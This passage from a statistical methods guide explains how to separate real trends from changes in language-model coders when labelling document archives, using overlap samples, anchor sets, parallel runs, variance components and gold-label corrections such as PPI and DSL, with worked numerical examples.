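| True share in the second year | New coder's sensitivity and specificity | Share the new coder reports |
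|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.90 and 0.90 | 26% |
| 28% (a rise) | 0.80 and 0.95, the same as the old coder | 26% |
| 15% (a fall) | 0.94 and 0.86 | 26% |

These labels can't be used to separate change in the documents from change in the coder, because the old coder labelled every first-year document and the new coder labelled every second-year document. In a regression, the year and coder variables would be the same column of numbers. Separating the two requires new labels, either from one coder on both years or from both coders on the same documents.

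### Recoding the whole archive

The most thorough remedy is to have the new coder label every document from every year. That removes the effect of changing coders, but the trend is reliable only if the new coder's error rates do not depend on a document's age.

The design also fails if the group no longer has the documents, for example because a privacy rule required it to delete them. The group has to repeat the work each time it changes coder. It should keep the old labels when it recodes, because comparing them with the new ones shows how far the two coders differ in each year.

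### The overlap sample

An overlap sample measures the same difference on fewer documents. The group draws 500 first-year documents at random and has the new coder label them. The old coder's labels are already on file, so this works even after the provider has retired the old model. If the two coders' errors are independent, the expected counts are:

| | New coder: yes | New coder: no |
|---|---|---|
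| **Old coder: yes** | 74 | 26 |
| **Old coder: no** | 56 | 344 |

The old coder marked 100 of the 500 documents and the new coder marked 130, so the shift is 30 documents, or 6 points. The coders disagree on 82 documents, or 16.4 percent. Only these 82 affect the precision of the estimate. With $b$ documents that go from no to yes, $c$ that go from yes to no, and $n$ in total, the standard error of the shift is

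$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{500}\sqrt{82 - \frac{30^2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 9.5 points. The group can be confident that the new coder marks more documents, but it does not know whether the shift is closer to 3 points or 9.

Having both coders label the same documents greatly reduces the standard error of the difference between them. If each coder had labelled its own random 500, the standard error would be about 2.7 points. It is smaller still when the coders share errors. If the new coder had kept all 100 of the old coder's yeses and added 30, the standard error would be 1.1 points.

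These figures treat the 500 documents as a sample from a large pool. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 6,400 documents, more than the group collects in six years. But if the group only wants to know what the new coder would have reported for the first year, it can recode all 1,000 of that year's documents and have no sampling error. Recoding that many documents with a model is usually affordable.

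The group can then subtract the shift from its published series. In the version of the example where the true share rises from 20 to 26 percent while the coder changes, the published rise is 10.8 points. Subtracting the 6.0-point shift leaves 4.8 points, the rise the new coder would have shown if it had coded both years. With the overlap of 500, that figure could range from about 1.3 to 8.3. The true rise is also 6.0 points, and the 1.2-point gap comes from the new coder's own errors, which the overlap sample cannot remove.

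The subtraction assumes that the shift is the same for documents outside the sample. Suppose the new coder adds 2 points on strategy papers and 10 points on guidance notes. If the first year has equal numbers of each, the average shift in the overlap sample is 6 points. If guidance notes make up three quarters of the second year, the shift there is 8 points, and subtracting 6 leaves a false rise of 2 points. The group could measure the shift separately for each kind of document and weight the results by the second year's mix, but only for characteristics that it has recorded. If the old model is still running, drawing overlap documents from both years is safer.

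The overlap sample also does not show which coder is right. In this example, the new coder corrects 36 of the old coder's errors and makes 46 new ones, but the group sees only that 56 labels moved one way and 26 the other. To find out which coder is more accurate, someone has to read the 82 disputed documents. The other 418 don't affect that comparison because the coders are either both right or both wrong. Estimating the true share also requires gold labels for documents on which the coders agree.

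### Parallel runs in official statistics

Statistical offices face the same problem when they redesign a survey. In *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (2017), van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, of the Dutch and Australian statistical offices, describe how offices try to avoid mistaking a change in measurement bias for a real change. The paper uses "discontinuity" for the jump that a redesign causes. While a survey stays the same, its bias can't be seen in the results. When the survey changes, an office can estimate the difference between the old bias and the new one, but it can't estimate either bias on its own.

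The standard method is a parallel run, in which the statistical office conducts the old and new surveys side by side for a time, ideally assigning people to them at random. In 2005, after budget cuts, Statistics Netherlands replaced its crime survey with one that used a new questionnaire and some telephone interviews, and it had no money for a parallel run. The estimated number of offences rose sharply and unexpectedly while the government was pursuing a strong policy to reduce crime. The office then had to use a statistical model to separate the effect of the redesign from any real change. When it redesigned the survey again in 2008, it ran a parallel survey of about 6,500 people alongside the regular survey of 19,000.

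The model treats the series as a smooth trend plus a step at the date of the redesign. It needs no data beyond the series itself, but it must describe the real trend correctly, because it attributes any sudden jump at that date to the new survey. If a redesign coincided with the start of a financial crisis, the estimated step would combine the effects of both. The model also needs many observations after the change. In one simulation based on the Australian labour force survey, the estimated step took about 12 months of monthly data to settle. A group that codes documents once a year would have only one observation in the first year after switching language models, and the model could only treat it as an outlier.

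Parallel runs are expensive. The Australian office wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting a discontinuity of 2.5 percent in the number of unemployed people, which would have required running both surveys at full size for 18 months. In the simulations, a half-size parallel run over the same period, combined with the time-series model, reached the required precision nine months after the changeover, while the model alone never reached it.

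A change in how documents are coded is easier to check than a change of questionnaire because the same document can be coded twice. Answering the old questionnaire can affect how a person answers the new one, so survey offices usually compare separate groups of people. Van den Brakel and colleagues note that offices can avoid new data collection when a redesign affects only how they process the answers. When European offices replaced their classification of business activities in 2008, they could measure the effect by classifying the same businesses under both systems, although they needed extra information about each business. A change of coder resembles that reclassification more than it resembles a new questionnaire.

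Two rules for running an old and a new survey in parallel also apply to coding with language models. The first is that an office should not adjust the new survey during the parallel run, because any adjustment makes the results out of date. Likewise, a group that edits its prompt after coding the overlap sample has to code the sample again. The second is to decide whether the aim is to measure the whole change or to explain it. Using only two conditions, old and new, gives the most precise measure of the total effect. A group that has changed both the model and the prompt needs all four combinations to find out how much each one contributed.

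*Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection* (Smith et al., 2024) describes the recommended sequence for changing a survey's method, which is to start with a small experiment, extend the new method if no large change appears, and finally keep only a small part of the survey on the old method. A coding group could follow this sequence if it started when the provider announced the old model's retirement, while both models were still available.

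### Anchor sets

An overlap sample covers one change of coder. An *anchor set* is a fixed set of documents that researchers code again at every wave. Since the documents stay the same, any change beyond rerun noise in the share of them given a particular code must come from the coder. The researchers subtract that change from the series.

An anchor set has an advantage when the coder changes repeatedly. If the group measures four swaps with four separate overlap samples of 500, the standard error of the total adjustment is about 3.6 points, compared with 1.8 for one swap. With an anchor set, the group can compare the first and latest coders' labels directly on the same documents, so the standard error depends only on how much those two coders disagree.

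*Who Drifted* tests anchor sets in a system where one model continuously scores another system's output. The design runs two alarms, one on the scores of new items and one on the scores of the anchors. If both go off close together, it attributes the change to the scoring model, because a change in that model would set off both. In one test, the scoring model changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored most qualities 0.02 to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five new items, the design detected the swap in all 60 simulated streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every twenty new items, it detected the swap in 4 of 60 streams of each kind.

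Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In a simulation of a much harsher scoring model, detection with the smaller anchor set was so slow that the design attributed the change to the monitored system in 48 of the 60 chatbot streams in which only the scorer had changed. A more realistic test gave the same model a stricter scoring prompt. With the larger anchor set and a long waiting period before a verdict, the design correctly attributed the change to the scorer in 110 of 120 chatbot streams.

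A group that codes once a year doesn't need a continuous alarm, since it can code all its anchors at once. It can use the overlap formula to work out how many it needs. *OLAF* (2025), a set of guidelines for labelling data in software engineering research, suggests keeping 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have labelled with substantial agreement, and recoding them whenever the model version, prompt or settings change. With the two coders in the invented example, the standard error of the shift would be 5.7 points for 50 anchors and 4.0 for 100. A set of this size can show that a coder has failed badly, but subtracting the measured shift from a trend could add more error than it removes.

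*OLAF* recommends tracking both agreement with the experts and the distribution of labels. The distribution is essential for measuring a trend, because the share of documents given a label can change while agreement stays level. The human labels are the same at every wave, so they cancel out in comparisons between waves and don't affect the measured shift. They are useful for judging which coder is closer to the experts.

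Anchors can also go out of date. If all the documents date from 2020, the set may not show how a new coder handles the vocabulary of 2030. The group can add new documents at each wave while continuing to recode the old ones. It should not publish the anchors with their labels, since later models might train on them and then do better on the anchors than on the rest of the archive. Camuffo and colleagues recommend keeping a similar fixed set for audits, rerunning it after every version change, and reporting the results from before and after. They also recommend recording the provider, model version, date and numerical precision, so that a later reader can tell what changed.

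### Is the difference larger than rerun noise?

If the share of anchor documents given a code moves by 0.8 points between waves, the coder may have changed, or the movement may be run-to-run variance. Clinical psychologists face a similar question when a patient's score improves after therapy. They use the Reliable Change Index, which divides the change in a score by the amount that measurement error alone would typically produce. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the index to compare two versions of a language model.

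Cacioli gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and to Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, all small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which gave a proportion correct per question. For each model, the measurement error is

$$SEM = SD\,\sqrt{1 - r}$$

where $SD$ is the spread of the proportions across questions and $r$ is their reliability from one half of the runs to the other. The index for a question is

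$$RCI = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{SEM_1^2 + SEM_2^2}}$$

A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the Llama pair, the errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so a question's proportion correct had to change by at least 0.167, or two answers in ten.

Llama's overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but 11.0 percent of the questions reliably improved and 10.3 percent reliably deteriorated. Cacioli also compared the two versions using single runs at temperature 0. This comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them had not reliably changed. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Comparing a single run before and after a swap is therefore an unreliable way to identify which documents the new coder codes differently.

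The threshold is too low for borderline questions because it uses one average error for every question. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its totals from two sets of ten runs will differ by two or more about half the time by chance alone, and the index would count each such difference as reliable. Cacioli acknowledges that the noise is uneven and reports that an analysis with separate errors by difficulty found an even greater amount of reliable change. Still, in a test that shuffled the version labels, the number of questions on which Qwen 3 deteriorated was within what chance could produce.

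The same reasoning works better for a yearly share than for a single document. Suppose the group reruns its old coder ten times on 1,000 anchor documents, and the share varies with a standard deviation of 0.35 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.35 × √2, or about 0.5 points, and the threshold is 1.96 times that, or about 1 point. A movement of 0.8 points could be noise, but one of 6 points is too large. The reruns should be done on different days, since a hosted model may vary more between days than within one.

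The threshold applies to a single comparison. A group that tests its anchors at every wave is more likely to get a false alarm, with a probability of about 40 percent over ten waves if the tests are independent. In *Who Drifted*, repeating an ordinary 5 percent test after every new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed.

### A disputed anchor in human-rights data

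Sometimes the standard used to write the documents changes, and nobody can apply the old one again. Political scientists measure state repression by coding the annual human-rights reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. On these scales, average repression barely changed over 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that the reports became stricter because their writers looked harder for abuses, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse. The State Department's report on Guatemala grew from 3,930 words in 1981 to 32,064 in 2001, but coders rated torture as "frequent" in both years.

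Each year's reports reflect that year's standard, so year and standard coincide just as year and coder do in the invented series. Fariss separates them with a statistical model in which each country has a true but unobserved level of respect for rights in each year, $\theta_{it}$. The probability that scale $j$ puts the country in category $k$ or lower is

$$P(y_{itj} \le k) = F(\alpha_{tjk} - \beta_j\,\theta_{it})$$

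where $F$ is the logistic curve, $\beta_j$ is how closely the scale follows the true level, and $\alpha_{tjk}$ is the threshold between categories. For the eight scales based on the annual reports and similar Amnesty documents, the thresholds can move from year to year. For five other variables, which record events such as genocides, mass killings and political executions, they stay fixed. These five variables are the anchor. Fariss justifies this by pointing out that the researchers who compile the event data revise them as new evidence appears, and that mass killings are easier to identify than torture.

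Average respect for rights looks flat when every variable has fixed thresholds, but it improves from the late 1970s onward when the thresholds for the report-based scales can move. The second model also fits the data better, but this shows only that the report-based scales and the event data diverge. The conclusion that the reports became stricter assumes that the event data did not become more lenient, and Fariss considers such a change in the event data unlikely.

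In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), Filippov and Cingranelli, who helped create one of the report-based datasets, tested where the trend comes from. They replaced all the indicators of lesser violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got an identical improving trend. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that every indicator could have a similar effect on the scores, they found no improvement. Fariss later replied that their critique contains many factual errors and offers little evidence that the standard has stayed the same.

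The random-number result is expected given the model, because a scale whose thresholds can move freely every year helps to rank countries within a year but contributes almost nothing to the average trend, which then comes from the anchor. The result shows that the improvement is essentially a decline in mass killing. Fariss may still be right, but extending the improvement to torture requires assuming that torture and mass killing move together, which the data in the model cannot test.

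An anchor set of policy documents requires a much weaker assumption, since the anchors are the same kind of document as the rest of the archive. The group needs a stronger assumption if it chooses only clear cases as anchors because people agree on them, since a new coder might label every clear case as the old one did but label the doubtful documents differently.

### Coding in random order

A change in a hosted model can also create a false trend within a single coding run. Suppose the group codes its 20,000 documents in date order over two weeks, and halfway through, the provider makes an unannounced change that raises the coded share by 6 points. The shares for the last ten years will be 6 points too high. If the group shuffles the documents first, about half of each year's documents will be coded after the change, so every year's share will be about 3 points too high and the differences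 between years will hardly change. The number of a year's 1,000 documents coded after the change will vary by chance, but this will move that year's share by only about 0.1 points.

Coding the documents in random order also makes a change in the coder detectable, provided the group records when it coded each document. The first week's documents and the second week's are both random samples of the archive, so their coded shares should be nearly equal if the coder stayed the same. With 10,000 documents in each week, the difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a gap of 6 points would be obvious.

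The design assumes that the provider's changes do not depend on which documents the group sends, which seems safe. The group cannot, however, shuffle documents that do not exist yet, such as next year's policy papers, into this year's run. In a wave-by-wave series, the group can instead mix the anchor documents at random among the new ones, so that both are coded under the same hosting conditions.

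### Crossing documents, models, prompts and runs

The designs so far compare two particular coders, but a group may also want to know how much its results depend on which reasonable coder it chose. In a *crossed design*, several models label the same documents with several prompts, and each combination of model and prompt runs more than once. Generalizability theory, a statistical method, then divides the variation in the labels into *variance components*, one for each source.

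Let $D$, $M$, $P$ and $R$ be the numbers of documents, models, prompts and runs per combination. The variance of the average label, which for yes/no coding is the coded share, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_d}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_p}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{MP} + \frac{\sigma^2_{dm}}{DM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{dp}}{DP} + \frac{\sigma^2_{dmp}}{DMP} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{DMPR}$$

The component $\sigma^2_m$ is large if some models label more documents "yes" overall than others, and $\sigma^2_{dm}$ is large if models differ in which documents they label "yes". The prompt components measure the same differences between prompts, and $\sigma^2_r$ is run-to-run variance. Three of the terms do not contain $D$, so coding more documents does not shrink them.

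*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a version of this formula that also includes temperature. In its simulations, ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of documents grew, because the intervals narrowed around an estimate that depended on one coder. In its applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones.

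In the safety application, three models judged 141 responses from AI systems as safe or unsafe. Differences in the models' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average, and disagreement about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5 percent, but its interaction with the model accounted for 12.4 percent. Using three prompts and three models instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight runs with the three models would cut it by only about 5 percent more, at 120 times the cost of one prompt and one model.

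The number of repeated runs needed therefore depends on the purpose. To label single documents, Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five prompt wordings, each run twenty times on two models, or 120 to 200 requests per document. That many can show how unstable a document's label is, but most would be unnecessary for estimating the share of documents with a given label each year.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates data in which three models score 120 written requests from 0 to 5, using four prompts and five runs. Scores from the same model and prompt were consistent across runs, with alphas from 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of a single score fell to 0.74 once other models and prompts counted as equally acceptable. Using five runs raised it to only 0.78, while using four scores spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

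Kishore's components also show why a trend needs the same coders in every year. Putting them into the formula for two years of 1,000 documents each gives these standard errors for the difference between the yearly averages:

| Coders | Standard error of the change (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| One model and prompt in the first year, a different model and prompt in the second | 0.53 |
| Three models and four prompts in the first year, all different ones in the second | 0.29 |
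| One model and prompt, the same in both years | 0.05 |
| Three models and four prompts, the same in both years | 0.05 |

When the same coders label both years, their overall strictness cancels out of the difference, whereas averaging over a new panel each year does not fully remove it. The last two rows assume that every model shows the same change between years, which is often false. The crossed design can test this assumption if all its models and prompts code documents from every year. The group then adds a component for the interaction between year and model, which measures how much the trend differs between models. If three models show rises of 1, 4 and 7 points, the estimated trend depends heavily on the choice of model.

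Three models are too few to estimate the models' strictness component well. In Kishore's example, its 95 percent interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136 around an estimate of 0.077. Prompts are easier to add than models, because few models are both good enough and different enough from one another. Kishore suggests using six to ten prompt wordings that two experts have checked for equivalence. Messing treats the models as a fixed set that the researcher deliberately chose, which limits the claim to the results those particular models would produce.

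A crossed design also cannot detect an error that all its coders share. Kishore simulated such an error by making the models, but not the human raters, give higher scores to longer texts. The models' average score still correlated with the average human score at 0.88 and passed the usual tests of agreement. A separate regression showed that the models' scores rose, relative to the human ones, by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. If the documents in an archive grew longer by one standard deviation between two waves, the whole panel's scores would rise by about 0.23 points from this bias alone. The regression could detect the bias only because people had scored the same texts.

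## Correcting a trend with human labels or several models

Overlap samples and anchor sets can remove the effect of a change of coder from a trend, but not the new coder's own errors. Correcting those errors requires estimating them in each wave. Gold labels are the most dependable way to do this, but several imperfect coders can sometimes replace them.

### Inverting the coded share

The formula for the coded share turns a true share into a coded one. Solving it for $p$ does the reverse:

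$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the first wave, the old coder's 20 percent becomes (0.20 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 = 20 percent. In the second wave, the new coder's 30.8 percent becomes (0.308 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 26 percent. The corrected change is 6.0 points, equal to the real change.

This works only because the correction for each wave uses the error rates of the coder that labelled it. If the group had measured sensitivity and specificity only in the first wave and reused them, the corrected share for the second wave would have been (0.308 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75, or 34.4 percent. The corrected rise would have been 14.4 points, further from the truth than the uncorrected 10.8. The formula divides by a number smaller than 1, so it enlarges any coder effect that it fails to remove. If the true share had stayed at 20 percent, the six-point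 effect of the coder swap would have become eight points.

Applying the first year's error rates to later years can also fail when the coder stays the same. In the archive that shifted from strategy papers to guidance notes, the coded share rose from 19.6 to 23.6 percent while the true share stayed at 20 percent. Correcting both figures with the first year's error rates gives 20.0 and 25.3 percent, so the false trend grows from 4.0 to 5.3 points.

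A different correction uses the share of documents marked "yes" that really are cases, and the share of those marked "no" that are. In the first wave, 80 percent of the documents the old coder marked "yes" contain an obligation, as do 5 percent of those it marked "no". If the same coder marks 245 documents "yes" in the second wave, the estimate is 0.80 × 245 + 0.05 × 755, or about 234 documents. That is a rise of 3.4 points, compared with a real rise of 6.0 and an uncorrected one of 4.5. The correction makes the trend less accurate because the two percentages depend on how common obligations are.

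Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, prove that this second method, the calibration estimator, is always biased toward showing too little change when an office reuses old labels. If a coder's sensitivity and specificity are both 95 percent or lower, the method understates any real change by at least 19 percent, however many gold labels it uses. With fresh gold labels from the period in question, the ranking reverses, and the calibration estimator has the smaller average error of the two. Meertens and colleagues defend reusing sensitivity and specificity only between consecutive months or quarters and with an unchanged classifier, so their defense does not cover a yearly series in which the model changes.

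### The corrected value

Two methods published in 2023, prediction-powered inference (PPI) and design-based supervised learning (DSL), avoid assumptions about the coder's error rates. In their simplest form they share one formula. The group draws some documents at random for gold labelling and gives every document a corrected value:

$$\tilde{y}_i = m_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(g_i - m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the machine label (1 for yes, 0 for no), $g_i$ is the gold label, $S_i$ is 1 if the group sampled the document and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the document's probability of being sampled.

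If the group samples 200 of the wave's 1,000 documents, $\pi_i$ is 0.2 and each error in the sample counts five times, once for itself and four times for the documents nobody checked. Documents outside the sample keep their machine labels, as do sampled documents that the machine labelled correctly. A sampled false alarm gets 1 + 5 × (0 − 1), or −4. A sampled missed case gets 0 + 5 × (1 − 0), or 5. The group uses only the averages of these values, so it doesn't matter that −4 makes no sense as a label for one document.

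In the second wave, the new coder marks 308 documents, 74 of them false alarms, and misses 26 obligations. A typical gold sample of 200 would contain about 15 of the false alarms and 5 of the missed cases, so the coder would overcount by about 10 in the sample. Multiplying that by five and subtracting it from 308 gives 258, close to the true 260.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) proves in one line that the method is unbiased. Over all the samples the group might have drawn, $S_i/\pi_i$ averages 1, so a document's corrected value averages $m_i + (g_i - m_i) = g_i$ and the machine label cancels. This holds however $m_i$ was produced, even if the coder is biased, treats old documents differently from new ones, or is a different model in every wave. If the coder answered "no" to everything, the formula would use only the gold labels. A bad coder makes the estimate noisier but doesn't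 bias it.

PPI usually puts the machine label itself into the formula. DSL first trains a small model to predict the gold label from the machine label and other known facts, such as the year and type of document, then uses the prediction in place of $m_i$ (Egami and Shin, 2026, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*). To keep memorised answers out of the predictions, the researcher splits the documents into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others (cross-fitting). Regressing the corrected values on the year then gives the trend.

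### Random gold labels in every wave

The proof requires every document to have a known, nonzero chance of getting a gold label. If the group gold-labels only first-wave documents, second-wave documents have no chance of getting one, and there are no gold labels to correct them with. Pooling the waves doesn't help, because the old coder's misses and false alarms balance in the first wave. The pooled correction would be about zero, and the published rise would stay at 10.8 points.

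Random sampling matters as much as coverage. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that hand-coding only the most recent, most ambiguous or easiest documents invalidates the correction. Researchers can still give doubtful documents a higher chance of selection if they record that chance and use it as $\pi_i$. The gain from doing so may be small. *Who Drifted* cites a 2026 proof that, for estimating an average, choosing documents adaptively by the model's uncertainty is no better in large samples than a fixed budget.

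### What 200 gold labels per wave can detect

The table compares several ways of using 200 gold labels per wave of 1,000 documents when the old coder codes the first wave and the new one codes the second. It shows how much the estimated change would vary by chance if the true share were 20 percent in both waves. The figures come from standard variance formulas like those in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

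| Method | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|
| Gold labels alone, ignoring the machine labels | 4.0 points |
| Inverted formula, with each wave's own error rates | 3.7 points |
| Corrected values | 3.2 points |
| Corrected values, with the best weight on the machine labels | 3.0 points |
| Gold labels on all 2,000 documents | 1.8 points |

The inverted formula does poorly because it estimates sensitivity from only about 40 true cases per wave and then divides by the slope. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is always more precise than the inverted formula in large samples.

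With a standard error of 3.2 points, a change has to reach about 6.3 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. The group would therefore detect a real rise from 20 to 26 percent a little under half the time. With gold labels alone, it would detect the rise about three times in ten.

Coding more documents by machine barely helps. With 10,000 documents per wave and the same 200 gold labels, the standard error falls only from 3.2 to 3.0 points, because the gold sample still limits how precisely the group can measure the model's errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point rise, the group would need about 600 gold labels in each wave of 1,000 documents, which is so many that it might as well have people code all of them.

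The corrected values can even be less precise than the gold labels alone. As a rough rule, this happens when the coder's error rate exceeds $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the category's true share. That threshold is 16 percent for a true share of 20 percent but under 5 percent for a true share of 5 percent. For a category found in 5 percent of documents, the old coder mislabels 5.75 percent of all documents, and the standard error for one wave is 1.6 points, compared with 1.5 from the gold labels alone.

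The remedy is to multiply the machine label by a weight, $\lambda$, wherever it appears in the formula. A $\lambda$ of 1 gives the corrected value above, and a $\lambda$ of 0 ignores the machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the method as unbiased for any fixed weight and says a suitable weight guarantees a variance no larger than that from the human labels alone. In the rare-category example, the best weight is about 0.45, which lowers the standard error to 1.3 points.

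Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference*, show the same thing in a regression. They simulated data in which one variable had either no effect on the outcome, after controlling for another, or an effect of 1, and used a random forest to predict the outcome. When the true effect was zero, regressing the uncorrected predictions on the variable gave an estimate of about 0.5, and none of the 95 percent confidence intervals contained zero. PPI removed the bias, but its intervals were 0.276 wide on average, compared with 0.203 using the 500 gold-labelled cases alone. The weighted version narrowed them to 0.202, so the predictions gave almost no gain in precision over the gold labels alone.

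### Interval widths with real coders

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera measured the loss of precision from correction on the tweets by members of Congress, where every text-generating model had reversed the sign of the difference between the parties. DSL brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the estimate from the full set of gold labels. The next table shows the widths of the 95 percent intervals when the correction used gold labels for 10 percent of the tweets. A width of 0.25 means 25 percentage points.

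| Labels used | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| DSL with the worst coder | 0.46 |
| DSL with the best coder | 0.30 |
| The 10 percent gold sample alone | 0.25 |
| Gold labels on every tweet | 0.08 |

Even the best coder made the interval wider than the human labels alone would have. The worst one mislabelled 48 percent of the tweets, and $p(1-p)$ can never exceed 25 percent, so the rough rule predicts a wider interval for that coder. A researcher with a small gold sample also can't be sure in advance which coder is best. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call this a lottery, and they concede that always needing a human sample calls the models' usefulness into question.

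They built an ensemble by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the gold label from the labels of three open-weight models (Gemma, Llama and Mistral), and used the resulting probability as the machine label in DSL. The ensemble's interval was narrower than the best single coder's by 23 percent with a tenth of the tweets gold-labelled, 24 percent with a fifth and 15 percent with half. With a tenth gold-labelled, the ensemble's interval was about as wide as the one from the gold sample alone. The gains were smaller on the other two datasets, which cover political threats and campaign advertisements.

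The ensemble may look slightly better in this test than it would in use, because Timoneda and Vallejo Vera fitted its weights on a fully gold-labelled half of the data. But with only three labels to weigh, a few hundred gold labels would probably do nearly as well. For a large archive, they recommend training RoBERTa, the older and smaller model, on the gold labels and correcting its output. The average text-generating model needed gold labels on 18.8 percent of the documents to match the interval RoBERTa gave with 10 percent.

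These results fit the comparison of remedies by Baumann and colleagues, in which correction cut false positives sharply but missed many more real differences. For some series, correction does more harm than good. If the old coder had labelled both waves, the uncorrected rise would have been 4.5 points instead of 6.0. With chance error included, that estimate would typically miss the truth by about 2.4 points, and the corrected one by about 3.2. After the model swap, the uncorrected estimate would typically miss by more than 5 points. So correction with 200 labels is well worth doing when the coder has changed, but may not be when one coder with stable error rates has labelled everything. However, the group needs gold labels from both periods to know that the error rates are stable. Correction can help a great deal when the uncorrected labels are far off, as in the German debates, where about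 31 gold labels per decade roughly halved the error in the shares.

### Probabilities instead of yes or no

Licht's method of using a model's probabilities instead of its labels keeps documents the model is unsure about from changing category between runs. Wang and Li tested whether the probabilities also improve the correction. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to give each category a probability on three datasets, which cover opinion in news sentences, hate speech and types of protest event. They compared these probabilities with the labels derived from them.

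With the PPI-style formula, using probabilities instead of plain labels lowered the error in the regression coefficients in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4 to 20.8 percent. With DSL, the error fell by only 0.6 to 4.1 percent, presumably because DSL's prediction step already recovers some of the information that a plain label leaves out. The change only requires a different prompt, so it seems worth making wherever a group plans to correct its labels.

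Using a model's probabilities instead of its labels does not replace correction. Without gold labels, the probabilities did better than the labels in only five of the nine combinations. On the news sentences, switching from Qwen's labels to its probabilities raised the typical error from 12.3 to 16.8 percentage points without correction, but lowered it from 12.4 to 9.8 points with the PPI-style correction.

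The protest data are the closest to a trend, since the regression compared years as well as regions. The uncorrected estimates were off by 3.4 to 4.1 points, and every estimate corrected with 450 gold labels was off by more (4.1 to 5.4). The models' errors on that task were evidently so small that correcting them added more error, through noise, than it removed. Nobody could have known this without the full set of human labels that Wang and Li had.

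### Human labels that are wrong or drift

The proof of unbiasedness shows that the corrected values match the gold labels on average. If the people who make the gold labels become stricter or more lenient between waves, the corrected trend will include that shift.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a 2026 study of antithesis in research papers, shows how one person's labels can shift between sessions. Two people marked the passages they found annoying. One of them marked 5.6 percent of the passages from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0 percent in a second batch labelled on another day, and the rate was flat within each batch. A group that labelled one wave of documents by hand each January could mistake a shift like that for a trend in the documents. The shift did limited damage in this study because the passages came in random order, which protects comparisons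 between kinds of passage much as it protects a trend coded in a single run.

People can also drift within a single sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looked at crowd workers who each labelled 200 images in a row. Average accuracy was 94.9 percent, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably during the session. One improved over the first few images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, and declined in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers deliberately picked out such workers, so the study shows that this drift happens but not how often.

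For a trend, it is safest to have the same people label gold documents from all waves, shuffled together with dates removed. When a new wave arrives, the group can mix in some old gold documents to be labelled again as an anchor set for its human coders.

Gold labels can also be wrong without drifting. Projects often have two people label each sampled document and an expert settle some of the cases. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) applies the corrected-value formula twice to such data. First, a small model predicts the expert's label from the machine label and the two human labels, and the formula corrects that prediction using the cases the expert reviewed. The result then replaces $g_i$ in the usual formula. In simulations and on Wikipedia comments, the estimates had errors 10 to 17 percent smaller than estimates from the expert's labels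 alone, provided the ordinary human labels carried some information.

The method treats the expert's decision as correct by definition. It also requires the expert to review a random share of the documents on which the two people agreed. Many projects send the expert only the disagreements, so they never find the documents that both people got wrong.

### Three coders and no gold labels

Egami and Shin propose a method that replaces expensive gold labels with three or more imperfect coders. When three coders each answer yes or no, a document can get one of eight patterns of answers. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of yes documents, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each coder. If the coders' errors are independent of one another once the true label is known, the seven shares determine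 the seven unknowns. Under that assumption, the coders agree more often than chance only because all three respond to the truth, so their rates of agreement can be used to work out how accurate each one is.

The method uses each wave's own patterns, so it doesn't carry error rates over from one wave to the next, and the three coders can differ between waves. A group could keep using it as providers retire models.

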